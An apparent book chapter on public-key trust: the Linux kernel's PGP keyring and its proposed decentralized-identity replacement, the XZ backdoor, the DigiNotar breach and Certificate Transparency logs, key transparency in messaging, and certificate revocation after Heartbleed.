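Anvin had told developers to publish their keys on the public keyservers, but the flood of fake signatures in June 2019 made this impractical. Ryabitsev (2019) reported in *Distributing kernel developer PGP keys via pgpkeys.git* that people were avoiding the keyservers, so the keys on them were going out of date. Many developers had started to get keys from kernel.org's Web Key Directory instead, which in effect made the site a certificate authority. Anyone who broke into kernel.org again could have handed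 out false keys.

Ryabitsev found no existing service that preserved the web of trust. The keyserver keys.openpgp.org removed the signatures other people had made on a key. The system for updating the Web Key Directory did too, and also removed addresses outside kernel.org, although many developers have no address there. He therefore set up a Git repository of developers' keys, modelled on the keyring of Debian, a volunteer-run operating system built around the kernel. His export tool strips any signature made by a key outside the repository, so an attacker cannot flood a listed key with signatures from 10,000 throwaway keys.

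Newcomers need at least one signature from someone whose key is already in the kernel.org repository, according to its instructions, *Kernel developer PGP keyring*. This lets kernel.org trace every key back to Torvalds's through a chain of signatures. *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, an account by LF Decentralized Trust, the Linux Foundation branch promoting a replacement, gives the requirement as two signatures, but kernel.org, which sets the rule, requires only one.

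Users who follow the instructions mark Torvalds as a fully trusted introducer. Under GnuPG's default rule, their software can then accept keys that Torvalds signed, but not keys further along the chain unless the users also assign trust to the people in between. The longer chains therefore matter mainly for admission to the list.

To withdraw a bad key, its owner uploads a revocation to keys.openpgp.org. Kernel.org updates the repository from that server every week, and a script on the user's computer can fetch the changes every night. The script first checks that the latest update is signed by a key that the user or Torvalds has signed, and by default it ignores keys that are new to the user. A revocation can thus take about eight days to reach someone who runs the script nightly.

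### How close the list comes to a registry

Like a registry, the repository has an editor and a privileged starting point. Ryabitsev, the editor, could refuse a newcomer or delay a revocation. Someone who stole Torvalds's private key, the starting point, could certify false keys that everyone who had followed the instructions would accept, much as a thief could with a certificate authority's key.

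But the signatures come from the developers, and Ryabitsev cannot forge them. If he dropped developers from the list, they would still have their keys and all the signatures on them. Anyone can copy the repository and edit the copy, as Uwe Kleine-König, a kernel developer who works on the keyring, has done. Users can also start from a key other than Torvalds's and judge the same signatures from there. The kernel therefore has a central list, but developers don't need to be on it to have an identity.

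The editors of Debian's keyring have more power than their kernel counterparts, because a Debian developer whose key is removed loses the right to publish. Debian's developers use their keys to authenticate uploads and can publish software without prior review. A kernel developer's key doesn't give its owner that right, because Torvalds and other maintainers still decide whether to accept the code. Debian's keyring also remains in active use, and the log that includes *Roll 2026.05.24 keyring update* (2026) records new versions in most months.

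### Why old signatures stop counting

An introducer's signature on a key covers a hash of the key and its owner's name. Many older signatures use SHA-1, a hash function that GnuPG now rejects by default. Verbücheln (2026), in *Re: Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, explains that an attacker could create two identities with the same SHA-1 hash and let people sign one of them. The signatures would also be valid for the other, which could carry someone else's name.

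Verbücheln was answering Jacob Bachmeyer, who thought that OpenPGP was still safe because nobody can construct a match for an existing hash. That limit protects an honest owner's key, but it doesn't protect an introducer whom an attacker asks for a signature, because the attacker can prepare two identities with matching hashes in advance.

Kleine-König (2025), in *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1*, warned that a large part of the kernel community relied on signatures made when SHA-1 was still considered safe. If software ignores those signatures, a key that depends on them loses its path to Torvalds's key.

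This can happen even if the key's owner is genuine and nobody has stolen the key, simply because the introducers have not signed it again with a newer hash function. Ulrich and colleagues found the worldwide PGP web robust when they removed keys at random, but retiring a hash function removes signatures throughout a web at once.

An introducer who is still active and sure of a key can sign it again from home. The developer Paul Walmsley re-signed some keys, according to the log of Kleine-König's version of the repository, *ukleinek's fork of pgpkeys.git*. Introducers who have left the project are unlikely to do this. The people they vouched for then have to meet someone else, so a web of trust shrinks unless its members keep meeting.

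Kleine-König helped to organise a keysigning meeting at a conference in Nice in May 2025. The participants first confirmed that they all had the same list of key fingerprints, then checked each other's passports. He also changed the keyring's tools to ignore SHA-1 signatures. He noted that this weakened his own connection to Torvalds and that others fared worse.

Debian had faced a similar problem with keys that were too short to be safe. When it removed them in January 2015, about a quarter of its developers lost their access, although many had probably already stopped contributing.

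The kernel's key list remained active despite losing its old signatures. According to the 2026 log of *Kernel developers PGP keys*, the main repository, its maintainers were removing SHA-1 signatures and had added seven new keys in about two weeks. They also wrote a script to warn owners before their keys expired.

### The XZ backdoor

In March 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression package that most Linux systems include. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* traces how someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work for the project for more than two years before inserting the backdoor. Meanwhile, several other accounts urged the project's founder, Lasse Collin, to give Tan more control. Many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen data, so the accounts were probably fake. In late 2022 Collin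 added Tan to the project's GitHub organisation and began sharing bug reports with him.

The signatures were valid throughout. In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu, confirms that Tan created and signed the two releases with the backdoor. Fedora, another Linux distribution, had held Tan's public key since May 2023, and Björn Persson observed on its mailing list that older releases had apparently used the same key. He could not tell from the signatures whether an attacker had been preparing for a long time or had taken over an honest developer's key and accounts.

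A certificate would not have helped Fedora, because Tan's key did belong to the developer known as Jia Tan. The project had trusted Tan because of his work. A participant in the 2011 kernel discussion, quoted in LWN's *Re: kernel.org status*, had suggested that an impostor with a long record of contributions might be worth more to the project than the real person whose name he used. Judging by past contributions is sensible for most contributors, but Tan built up his record in order to abuse the trust it earned him.

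A passport check would have made the attack harder, since someone would have had to appear in person or obtain false papers, but it would not have revealed that person's intentions. Gleixner had pointed out that fake papers also work at key-signing events, and in 2006 a Debian developer had tested his colleagues by presenting an identity card from a fictional state.

### The proposed replacement, step by step

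In October 2024 Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, cited the XZ attack when he asked the foundation's members for a new system. He wanted developers to be able to prove, without a central database of identities, that they were real people with real relationships to one another. LF Decentralized Trust faults the PGP web of trust for letting everyone see who has signed whose key and for requiring people to sign and maintain the keys by hand.

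Suppose Tom, a new contributor, wants to join the kernel project, and Mira, an established maintainer, knows him. The proposal combines the designs of LF Decentralized Trust and Affinidi, a company that is building the software:

1. Tom creates a decentralised identifier (DID). He shows a recognised issuer, such as his employer, a government authority or the Linux Foundation, that he is a real person, and it gives him a credential to that effect.
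2. Tom and Mira each have a program called a verifiable trust agent, which can be driven by AI. The two programs exchange DIDs that Tom and Mira use only with each other, and open a private channel.
3. Through these programs, Tom and Mira each sign a verifiable relationship credential containing both of these DIDs. This takes the place of a signature on a PGP key.
4. The kernel project, which has a DID of its own, gives Tom a membership credential. He can also show it to other open-source projects.

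The DID addresses a weakness of PGP. When Tom changes his key, his DID stays the same, so Mira doesn't have to vouch for him again. In a discussion started by the Linux developer Foxboron, one participant argued that many maintainers had kept the same signing key for more than ten years because PGP ties it so closely to their identity.

Vouching still becomes outdated with DIDs. Mira's signature on the credential depends on a hash function and a signing algorithm, which may one day become unsafe. Relationship credentials also expire by design, according to Affinidi's *The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?*. Mira's program could renew them automatically, but if it did so without asking her, the new credential would be based on no fresher knowledge of Tom than the old one.

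The private DIDs hide who knows whom, but Tom may still have to convince a stranger that a maintainer has vouched for him. For this, LF Decentralized Trust wants to use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The drawback is that outsiders could no longer inspect the whole web. Today anyone can use kernel.org's graphs to see the chain of people between Torvalds and a given developer.

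The membership credential would give the kernel project a more formal role than it has now. Ryabitsev's repository collects signatures that developers have made, but under the proposal the project itself would certify a developer as a member. Each project would control only its own membership, so there would be no single registry. Within the kernel, however, whoever issued the credentials would act much like a certificate authority.

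A membership credential counts as proof of personhood only if the community issues no more than one to each person. Its holder can then show that they are a unique human being without revealing anything else. If the issuer checks properly, this would limit how many members one attacker could invent. Such a limit might have hindered the accounts that pressured Collin, but only if he had ignored people without a credential, and projects usually accept complaints from anyone. Jia Tan might still have obtained a credential if a real person had played the part.

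Glenn Gore, Affinidi's chief executive, said that the system "doesn't completely erase" attacks like the one on XZ and only makes them harder to carry out. Affinidi argues that it is more difficult to corrupt someone with a long history and credentials from several independent issuers. But a well-funded attacker could also build such a history, and an honest maintainer could turn malicious after building one.

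### Demonstrations and decisions in 2026

At a Linux Foundation meeting on 25 February 2026, Gore demonstrated the system with Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer. He created an identity from scratch, published its DID, set up a relationship with another party and issued a relationship credential without involving a third party. The demonstration showed that the basic exchange works, but it did not show whether the system would keep out an impostor.

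About 200 people had tried the software at a conference earlier that week. Its promoters reported different figures for the trial. LF Decentralized Trust reported more than 650 new connections between people and another 250 between people and AI agents, while Affinidi reported 251 connections between participants and 148 relationship credentials. New users managed to operate the software, but neither set of figures measures how carefully they checked one another's identities before connecting.

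The promoters also described the project's progress differently. LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026), the programme for the February session, said the credentials "are being implemented to replace" the kernel's web of trust. Affinidi wrote after the session that the system was "still being explored". The Linux Foundation had published three pieces of code, including a package meant to let a project run its own community, but the working group had not finished the specifications. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML, 2026) reports that kernel maintainers held a workshop on relationship credentials at the end of the same week.

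LF Decentralized Trust hoped to have a version for the kernel ready for maintainers to review at their summit in Prague on 8 October. In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) promised to demonstrate in a conference talk there on 7 October that the system was "ready to be adopted by kernel.org". Open Source Summit Europe (2026) scheduled a talk for 9 October on how people and their AI agents can avoid dealing with impostors. The maintainers do not appear to have announced any decision in Prague to adopt the system.

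The replacement was already later than Ryabitsev had hoped. Around the turn of the year, after researchers disclosed a series of vulnerabilities in GnuPG, he told Foxboron that a replacement for the web of trust might arrive within a couple of months. He expected the kernel to have a way to stop depending on OpenPGP by the middle of 2026. The kernel still uses the PGP web of trust, according to the description of the October talk.

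Developers have so far discussed the proposal mostly in short social media exchanges and have offered little detailed technical criticism. When Thorsten Leemhuis posted the Linux Foundation's announcement, another developer asked whether the proposal was just the 30-year-old PGP web of trust again. Leemhuis replied that, according to the text, it would solve that system's problems with automation and scale, but that he hadn't looked closely enough to judge. Someone else complained that people who missed the February session couldn't follow the discussion because the recording had no usable picture and left out the audience's questions.

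Others doubted that developers needed such a complex system. Foxboron thought that in some cases a central party could sign a bundle of keys. The participant who had complained about old signing keys said that Arch Linux, another distribution, already has its own ways of identifying its maintainers, so it could publish a signed list of their keys without a new system of cryptographic identities. This would suit a project that already decides who its maintainers are, but everyone who used the list would have to trust whoever signed it.

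## DigiNotar and public logs of certificates

Web browsers rely on ready-made lists of this kind, accepting a website's public key if any CA on their list has certified it. In 2011, a break-in at the Dutch CA DigiNotar showed how much harm a single compromised CA can do. The break-in prompted the creation of public certificate logs, where domain owners can see who has certified keys for their domains.

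### How a browser checks a website

Suppose Harbour, the translation firm, has a website at harbour.example. When a visitor connects, the server sends a certificate for that name and a second certificate for the CA key that signed it. CAs usually keep their most important private keys, the root keys, offline. They use them to certify intermediate keys, which do the everyday signing. The browser starts with only the root certificates on its list, and makes four checks:

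1. The site's certificate contains the name harbour.example and has not expired.
2. The intermediate key verifies the signature on the site's certificate.
3. A root key on the browser's list verifies the signature on the intermediate certificate.
4. The server signs fresh data from this connection with the private key for the site's certificate.

Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft each run a root programme that decides which CAs go on their list of trusted CAs. Mozilla requires the CAs on its list to follow the public forums where people discuss new applications and policy changes. Much other software copies one of these lists. The four companies don't always agree, so a certificate may work in one browser and fail in another.

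Before a CA certifies harbour.example, it must check that the applicant controls the name. Most CAs do this through domain validation, which is automatic and can take seconds. The CA gives the applicant a random string, the applicant publishes it on the website or in the domain's DNS records, and the CA looks it up there. This shows that the applicant controlled the name at that moment, but not how the applicant behaves. A swindler who registers harbour-translations.example can get a certificate for it as easily as Harbour can for its own name, and browsers will accept both.

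By default, any CA on the list can certify any name. A domain's owner can publish a DNS record that names the CAs allowed to certify it, but only CAs consult this record, so it doesn't stop an intruder who controls a CA's systems. Every website therefore depends on the weakest CA. If a list had 100 CAs, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, wrote in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that a single rogue CA is enough to put everyone at risk, after false certificates were issued for one of its own services.

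### The break-in at DigiNotar

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the DigiNotar break-in for the Dutch interior ministry. The intruder entered through the company's public web servers on 17 June 2011 and moved through the office network. The CA servers had no direct connection to the internet, but the intruder reached them on 1 July by tunnelling through other machines, and eventually compromised all eight.

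DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. This made the keys hard to copy, but once an employee had activated a key with a smartcard, anyone who controlled the CA server could have the device sign whatever they liked. DigiNotar could not provide records of when its staff had activated most of the keys, but some servers had automatically signed lists of revoked certificates, which they could do only with an active key.

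The intruder produced the first false certificate on 10 July, after eight days of attempts, and the last known ones on 20 July. The investigators identified 531, including 26 for all of Google's subdomains, 25 for the CIA's website and 22 for Skype. There may have been more, because the intruder had tampered with the records, which DigiNotar kept on the compromised servers.

DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, when a routine test that had been out of order started working again and found certificates that did not match the company's records. DigiNotar revoked the ones it found and believed by the end of July that it had contained the break-in, but it had missed a certificate for Google. The company also ran an online service that browsers could use to check whether a certificate was still valid. The service returned the status "good" for the missed certificate even though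 it had no record of it.

It gave that answer 654,313 times between 30 July and 29 August, to 298,140 internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker probably planted false entries in DNS servers, so that people looking for Google reached a different server. The false certificate made this server look genuine, and its operator could have collected visitors' passwords. The number of addresses only roughly indicates the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some old browsers never used the service.

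The attack came to light because Google's browser, Chrome, had an extra rule about which certificates to accept for Google's own sites, a technique called pinning. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google forum. A browser that relied only on the usual list of CAs would have shown no warning, because DigiNotar's signature was valid.

On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that still trusted the company did the same. Nobody had a complete list of the false certificates, so they could not reject only those. DigiNotar's honest customers, including parts of the Dutch government, had to replace their certificates as well. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

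### A log that can only grow

A complete public list would have helped Google, which did not know that the false certificate existed, and the browser makers, who did not know how many others there were. Certificate Transparency, a system that engineers developed in response to the attack, aims to provide such a list. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify logs that anyone can read. When a CA certifies harbour.example, the process usually works like this:

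1. The CA sends several logs a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate.
2. Each log checks that the precertificate's chain ends at a root it accepts, then returns a signed timestamp. This is a promise to add the entry.
3. The CA includes the timestamps in the final certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate if it lacks valid timestamps. Many browsers require them from at least two logs.

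Like the PGP keyservers that attackers flooded in 2019, the logs never delete anything. But a log accepts only certificates that lead back to a recognised CA, so nobody can fill it with entries signed by throwaway keys.

A log's operator might still try to remove an embarrassing entry or change an old one. To make this detectable, the log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that reduces them all to a single hash. A log with seven certificates, E1 to E7, has this tree:

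```
                  root
               /        \
          h1234          h567
          /   \          /  \
       h12     h34     h56   h7
       / \     / \     / \    |
      h1 h2   h3 h4   h5 h6   E7
      |  |    |  |    |  |
      E1 E2   E3 E4   E5 E6
```

The log hashes each certificate. For the first certificate, E1, this gives h1 = H(0 ‖ E1), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The log then hashes the results in pairs, for example h12 = H(1 ‖ h1 ‖ h2), until a single hash, the root, remains. The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a hash inside the tree as a certificate. Any change to a certificate changes the root, which the log signs together with the number of certificates.

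Suppose E4 is Harbour's certificate, and a client wants proof that the log contains it. The client already has E4 and the signed root. The log sends an inclusion proof consisting of h3, h12 and h567, and the client computes:

1. h4 = H(0 ‖ E4)
2. h34 = H(1 ‖ h3 ‖ h4)
3. h1234 = H(1 ‖ h12 ‖ h34)
4. root = H(1 ‖ h1234 ‖ h567)

If the result matches the signed root, E4 is in the tree, because in practice nobody can find other hashes that lead to the same root. The proof grows by about one hash each time the log doubles in size, so for a log with a billion certificates it would contain about 30 hashes.

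The log can also prove that it has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the client saved the signed root, H(1 ‖ h12 ‖ h3), when the log had three entries. The log sends a consistency proof consisting of h3, h4, h12 and h567. The client recomputes the old root from h12 and h3. It then computes h34 from h3 and h4, and continues to the new root as before. If both roots match the signed ones, the first three entries have not changed. If the operator had altered E2 in the meantime, h12 would be different, and no set of hashes would produce both roots.

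Browsers can open a page without either proof by relying on the timestamps, which show only that the log operators have promised to add the certificate. Anyone who has a timestamp can later request an inclusion proof from the log. If the log can't supply one, the timestamp is evidence that the operator has broken its promise.

### Why a log detects false certificates but does not prevent them

A log checks that a certificate comes from a recognised CA, but not that the domain's owner asked for it. The false certificates from DigiNotar would have passed this test. If today's rules had applied in 2011, browsers would have rejected the false Google certificate unless the attacker logged it. Google could then have found the logged certificate soon after 10 July, seven weeks before a user's complaint revealed it. The certificate would still have worked until Google noticed it and browsers reacted.

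Someone therefore has to watch the logs. A domain's owner can run a monitor or pay a company to run one. A monitor is a program that regularly downloads new log entries and searches them for the owner's domain names. An owner who finds an unexpected certificate can ask the CA to revoke it, and can report the CA to the root programmes.

Even a company that specialises in monitoring logs can miss a false certificate. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the internet address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had made them for internal tests. All twelve appeared in public logs. Cloudflare runs logs and monitors them for its customers, but it learned of the certificates only in September 2025, from outsiders. By then, one had been valid for more than three months.

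Cloudflare's monitor had not raised alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. The company had also not turned on alerts for all its domains, because it received too many about its own routine certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, the company has since started to filter out the certificates it manages so that unexpected ones stand out.

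Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software did not accept Fina's certificates by default, but Microsoft's list of trusted CAs included Fina. Most programs that look up DNS names don't require certificates to be logged, so the certificates could have worked in some of them even if Fina had not logged them. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse, but the security blog Unmitigated Risk points out that nobody can tell how the holder of such a certificate has used its key. It adds that attackers can search the logs for careless CAs.

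### How browsers removed a CA in 2026

Root programmes now use the logs when they remove a CA. On 17 October 2026, a researcher called Wayne sent the programmes messages signed with eight intermediate keys belonging to the Indian CA eMudhra. The CA had generated the keys with so little randomness that anyone could work out the private keys from the public certificates. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), this had been possible since April 2025, and anyone who did it could have impersonated any website.

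Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates the same day, and Apple and Microsoft followed within three days. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome's users didn't have to update or restart their browser. Chrome blocked the keys rather than particular certificates, which mattered because another CA, Sectigo, had also certified some of those keys.

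The logs contained no certificates issued with these keys, which indicates that nobody had used the keys against browsers that require logging. Other software had less protection, and Linux distributions and the makers of widely used tools for Python, Node.js and Go had to release updates. Agents often connect to websites through such tools instead of a browser. If the tools don't require logging, an agent could accept an unlogged forged certificate.

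Chrome removed one of eMudhra's two roots and set a deadline for the other. Under Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, the browser was to reject certificates under the second root whose earliest log timestamp came after 16 November 2026, but continue to accept older ones. A CA that writes a false date in a certificate still cannot forge a log's timestamp. Customers with existing certificates under this root could keep using them while they moved to another CA, which DigiNotar's customers could not do.

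eMudhra had announced by then that it would leave the business of certifying websites worldwide. The Chrome Root Program still decided to act because the company had not convincingly shown that its other keys were safe. Removing a CA also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Mozilla's *eMudhra*, the public record of the incident, links to two reports of Indian government websites that no longer loaded securely.

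A root programme can also remove a CA without evidence of a break-in. In May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock by default because Google had lost confidence in their reliability. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* cites a rule that a CA's value to users must exceed the risk of keeping it. The web has no single registry of CAs, but public websites have little reason to buy certificates from a CA that the four big root programmes reject.

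### How a log can show two histories

A dishonest log operator can deceive readers without breaking any of the proofs by showing them different versions of the log, which is called a split view. Suppose the operator keeps two versions of the seven-entry tree. In one, E4 is a false certificate for harbour.example, and in the other it is a harmless certificate for another site. The operator shows the first tree to a visitor to Harbour's website and the second to Harbour's monitor. Both trees have valid signatures and proofs, so neither reader notices anything wrong.

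The operator then has to keep the two readers on separate versions permanently, because no consistency proof can lead from one version to the other. If the readers ever compare their signed roots, they will find two different ones for the same number of entries, which proves the fraud. Laurie and colleagues leave the method of comparison outside their specification and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Requiring timestamps from two logs makes the attack harder, because both logs then have to be run dishonestly.

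Messaging services use the same idea, known as key transparency, for their users' keys. Meunier and Galicer note in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* that users of encrypted messaging apps implicitly trust the service to give out the right keys. Signal records every change to its key directory in a log, as Yen (2026) describes in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*. Alice's app regularly checks her own entry, and Bob can check that he sees the same key for her. He has to repeat the check, because an attacker could insert a false key and later restore the right one. Two outside auditors, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits, sign each state of the log only once, so Signal cannot show Alice and Bob different versions unless the auditors help.

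Meta uses a similar system for WhatsApp and extended it to Messenger in November 2025, according to its *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025). An IETF standard was still in draft in June 2026. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* points out that Cloudflare now audits both WhatsApp and Signal, which concentrates trust in one company. The system also can't detect an attacker who takes complete control of Alice's account, because the log then shows the correct key for the account.

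### What a log would show about an agent

An agent could also use an ordinary web certificate. Suppose Harbour's translator has one for translator.harbour.example, its clients accept only logged certificates, and Harbour monitors the logs. The table shows what Harbour would learn from the logs.

| Event | New entry in the log? | What Harbour learns |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor gets a certificate for the translator's name | Yes | Someone has a certificate that Harbour did not order |
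| Harbour replaces the translator's key | Yes | The CA has issued the certificate it ordered |
| Harbour gives a copy its own key under the same name | Yes | The CA has issued the certificate it ordered |
| Harbour spawns a specialist under a new name | Yes | The CA has issued the certificate it ordered |
| Harbour runs the same key on a second server | No | Nothing |
| Harbour restores the translator from a backup | No | Nothing |
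| Harbour moves the translator and its key to another runtime | No | Nothing |
| A thief copies the translator's key | No | Nothing |

Certificate Transparency would therefore deal well with a CA that certifies an impostor, provided that Harbour reacts quickly. It would help clients less, because a client that sees a second certificate for the translator's name can't tell from the log whether it belongs to a replacement, a copy or an impostor. The client would have to ask Harbour, which knows which certificates it ordered.

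The log does not show where a key is being used, because using a key creates no new certificate. A short-lived certificate would limit how long a thief could use a stolen key, but only if the thief could not renew the certificate.

In *Private key leaks insights from certificate transparency*, Ferry and Valadon (2026) examined 945,560 private keys leaked on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and elsewhere. They matched 42,690 of the keys to 139,767 logged certificates, of which 2,622 were still valid. Anyone who had found the corresponding keys could have impersonated the websites that used those valid certificates. The logs helped the researchers identify which certificates the keys belonged to, but only after they had found the leaked keys elsewhere.

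## Heartbleed and the difficulty of revoking keys

When a private key leaks, like those that Ferry and Valadon found, its owner needs to revoke the certificate. Heartbleed, a bug that became public in April 2014, put the keys of up to 17% of the web's encrypted servers at risk at once. This let researchers count how many owners replaced their certificates and how many failed to revoke the old ones.

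### What the bug exposed

OpenSSL is a free library that many web servers use to encrypt connections. Its "heartbeat" message lets a visitor's computer check that a connection is still open. The visitor sends a short string and states its length, and the server sends the string back. From March 2012, new versions of OpenSSL did not check the stated length. A visitor could send a single byte, claim that it was 65,535 bytes long, and receive almost 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in the server's memory. An attacker could not choose which part of the memory to read, but could repeat the request indefinitely without OpenSSL recording it, and a reply might eventually contain the server's private key.

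The OpenSSL project released a corrected version on 7 April 2014, the day the bug became public. Installing it stopped the leak but did not secure keys that someone had already copied. Owners could not rule out that theirs had been copied, so they also needed to generate a new key, get a certificate for it and revoke the old certificate. If Harbour, the translation firm, had not revoked its old certificate, a thief with the old key could have kept impersonating its website until that certificate expired.

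### How website owners responded

The main study of the response to Heartbleed is *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues. They used 28 roughly weekly scans of the internet from between October 2013 and April 2014, and kept the 628,692 valid certificates belonging to the million most popular domains.

Most servers had installed the fix by the time of the tests in late April, so the researchers needed a way to recognise servers that had once been vulnerable. They checked which optional features each server supported, because only OpenSSL offered heartbeats without a certain other feature. This method correctly identified 98.1% of the 8,651 servers that another team had confirmed as vulnerable on 9 April.

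| About three weeks after the announcement | Result |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable certificates that owners had replaced | 28,652 of 107,712 (26.7%) |
| Vulnerable certificates that owners had revoked | Less than 13% |
| Certificates replaced because of Heartbleed that owners also revoked | 14,726 of 36,781 (40%) |
| Certificates replaced because of Heartbleed where the new one used the same key | 4.1% |

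The last two rows depend on an inference about why owners replaced their certificates. Zhang and colleagues attributed a replacement to Heartbleed if it came after the announcement, the old certificate had more than 60 days left, and the owner did not already replace certificates often. Some of these owners were only being cautious and may never have had a vulnerable server.

Owners who replaced a certificate but kept the same key gained no protection, because a thief could use the stolen key with the new certificate too. Reusing keys was common before Heartbleed, when up to 53% of new certificates had the same key as the ones they replaced. Administrators often sent the CA the same request file as the year before.

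People seem to have caused the delays. Fewer domains revoked certificates on each of the three weekends after the announcement. The CAs' systems did not cause the delays, since 95% of CAs had signed a new list of revoked certificates within the previous 24 hours. Zhang and colleagues concluded that either owners had not asked for revocation or CA staff had not yet entered the requests.

They also fitted a curve to the share of vulnerable certificates that owners had not revoked after *x* days:

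share = 0.179 · e^(−0.073x) + 0.830

The first term halves about every nine and a half days, so if the curve had continued to hold, owners would never have revoked about 83% of the vulnerable certificates. Three weeks of data can't establish that, but a later study by some of the same researchers found that owners soon went back to revoking certificates about as rarely as before. Of the certificates that owners had replaced but not revoked, 20% were due to remain valid for at least two more years.

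Mutton (2014) reports in *Certificate revocation* that the internet company Netcraft counted more than 80,000 revocations in the first week, so many owners did act quickly. Dumitraș (2014), who worked on the study with Zhang, thought that many of the others had not understood the danger of replacing a certificate without revoking the old one. Fees may have discouraged some owners, since the CA StartCom gave certificates away but charged $24.90 to revoke one.

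These figures cover keys that attackers could have copied, and nobody knows how many they did copy. Another research team searched old recordings of network traffic for attacks made before the announcement and found none. Many of the owners who did nothing may therefore have been unharmed, but they could not have known this.

### How browsers learn of a revocation, and how they miss it

*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome et al., 2015) tested whether 30 combinations of browser and operating system detected revoked certificates. The researchers created their own root certificate, installed it in each browser and set up 244 test cases in which a certificate was revoked or its status was unavailable. No desktop browser handled every case correctly, and none of the mobile browsers checked for revocation.

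The oldest method is the revocation list, in which a CA signs the serial numbers of all the certificates it has revoked. A browser has to download the whole list before it can safely open a page, even though it needs to check only one certificate. An entry takes up only about 38 bytes, but CAs revoke so many certificates that half of all certificates were covered by a list of 51 kilobytes or more. The largest list, from Apple, had over 2.6 million entries and took up 76 megabytes.

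A server can also receive a new revocation list without applying it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a system for removing suspicious devices from a network, in which the server that admits devices regularly fetches the latest list. The server software read the list into memory only when it started, so a device whose certificate had since been revoked could still connect until somebody restarted the software. Reloading the server's settings did not fix this in laboratory tests.

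Online status checks avoid the large download. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser sends the CA a query about one certificate and receives a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The exchange takes less than a kilobyte, but it reveals to the CA which website the visitor is about to open. If the CA's server fails and browsers require an answer, every website that depends on that server becomes unreachable.

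Most browsers therefore accepted a certificate if no answer came. This does no harm during an ordinary breakdown, but it doesn't stop someone who has stolen a key. To impersonate Harbour's website, a thief with its old key has to intercept a visitor's traffic, for example by controlling a café's wireless network, and can then usually block the status request too. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared these checks on his blog, ImperialViolet (2012), to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Of the desktop browsers that Liu and colleagues tested, only Internet Explorer 11 always rejected a website's certificate when it could not check the certificate's status.

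With OCSP stapling, the website fetches the CA's signed answer and sends it along with its certificate. The visitor's browser doesn't have to contact the CA, which solves the problems of privacy and delay. But website administrators had to turn stapling on, and in March 2015 only about 3% of certificates had stapling support on every server that used them. A thief can leave the answer out, and most browsers will connect anyway. A thief can also send a "good" answer saved from before the revocation, as ImperialViolet (2014) points out, because these answers usually remain valid for several days.

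Liu and colleagues describe a stand-off in which administrators argued that they need not revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocations, while browser makers defended not checking on the grounds that few administrators revoked certificates.

### Sending every revocation to the browser

Browser makers can also collect the CAs' revocation lists themselves and send a combined list to all their users in advance. The check then doesn't reveal which sites a user opens, and a thief on a café network cannot block it. But a list sent to every user has to be small. Google capped Chrome's at 250 kilobytes, and Liu and colleagues found that it contained only 0.35% of revoked certificates. Even for the thousand most popular domains, it contained only 41 of the 392 revoked certificates.

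Liu and colleagues suggested using a Bloom filter, a compact table that tests whether an item belongs to a set. It never misses a revoked certificate, but it also flags some good ones, so the browser would have to check each flagged certificate against the CA's list.

Firefox can now avoid that extra check. Mozilla uses the public certificate logs to work out in advance which good certificates a first filter would wrongly flag, then builds a second filter that separates them from the revoked ones. Mozilla's *CRLite* reports a download of about 300 kilobytes a day per user, compared with 300 megabytes for a full set of the CAs' lists. Firefox updates its data every 12 hours. Chrome's list was about 600 kilobytes by then and contained about 1% of revocations.

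Mozilla turned the system on for all desktop users with Firefox 137 and later began to extend it to Android. This weakens the claim that revocation cannot work on the web, at least for Firefox users and certificates that appear in the logs, but agents that connect through other software do not benefit.

CAs are closing their online status services. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates and is the largest CA, shut its service down on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason. A CA could accidentally keep records of which websites people visit, or a court could order it to collect them. The service was also expensive to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Google Trust Services postponed the end of its own service until 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (*October 2025*,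 2025).

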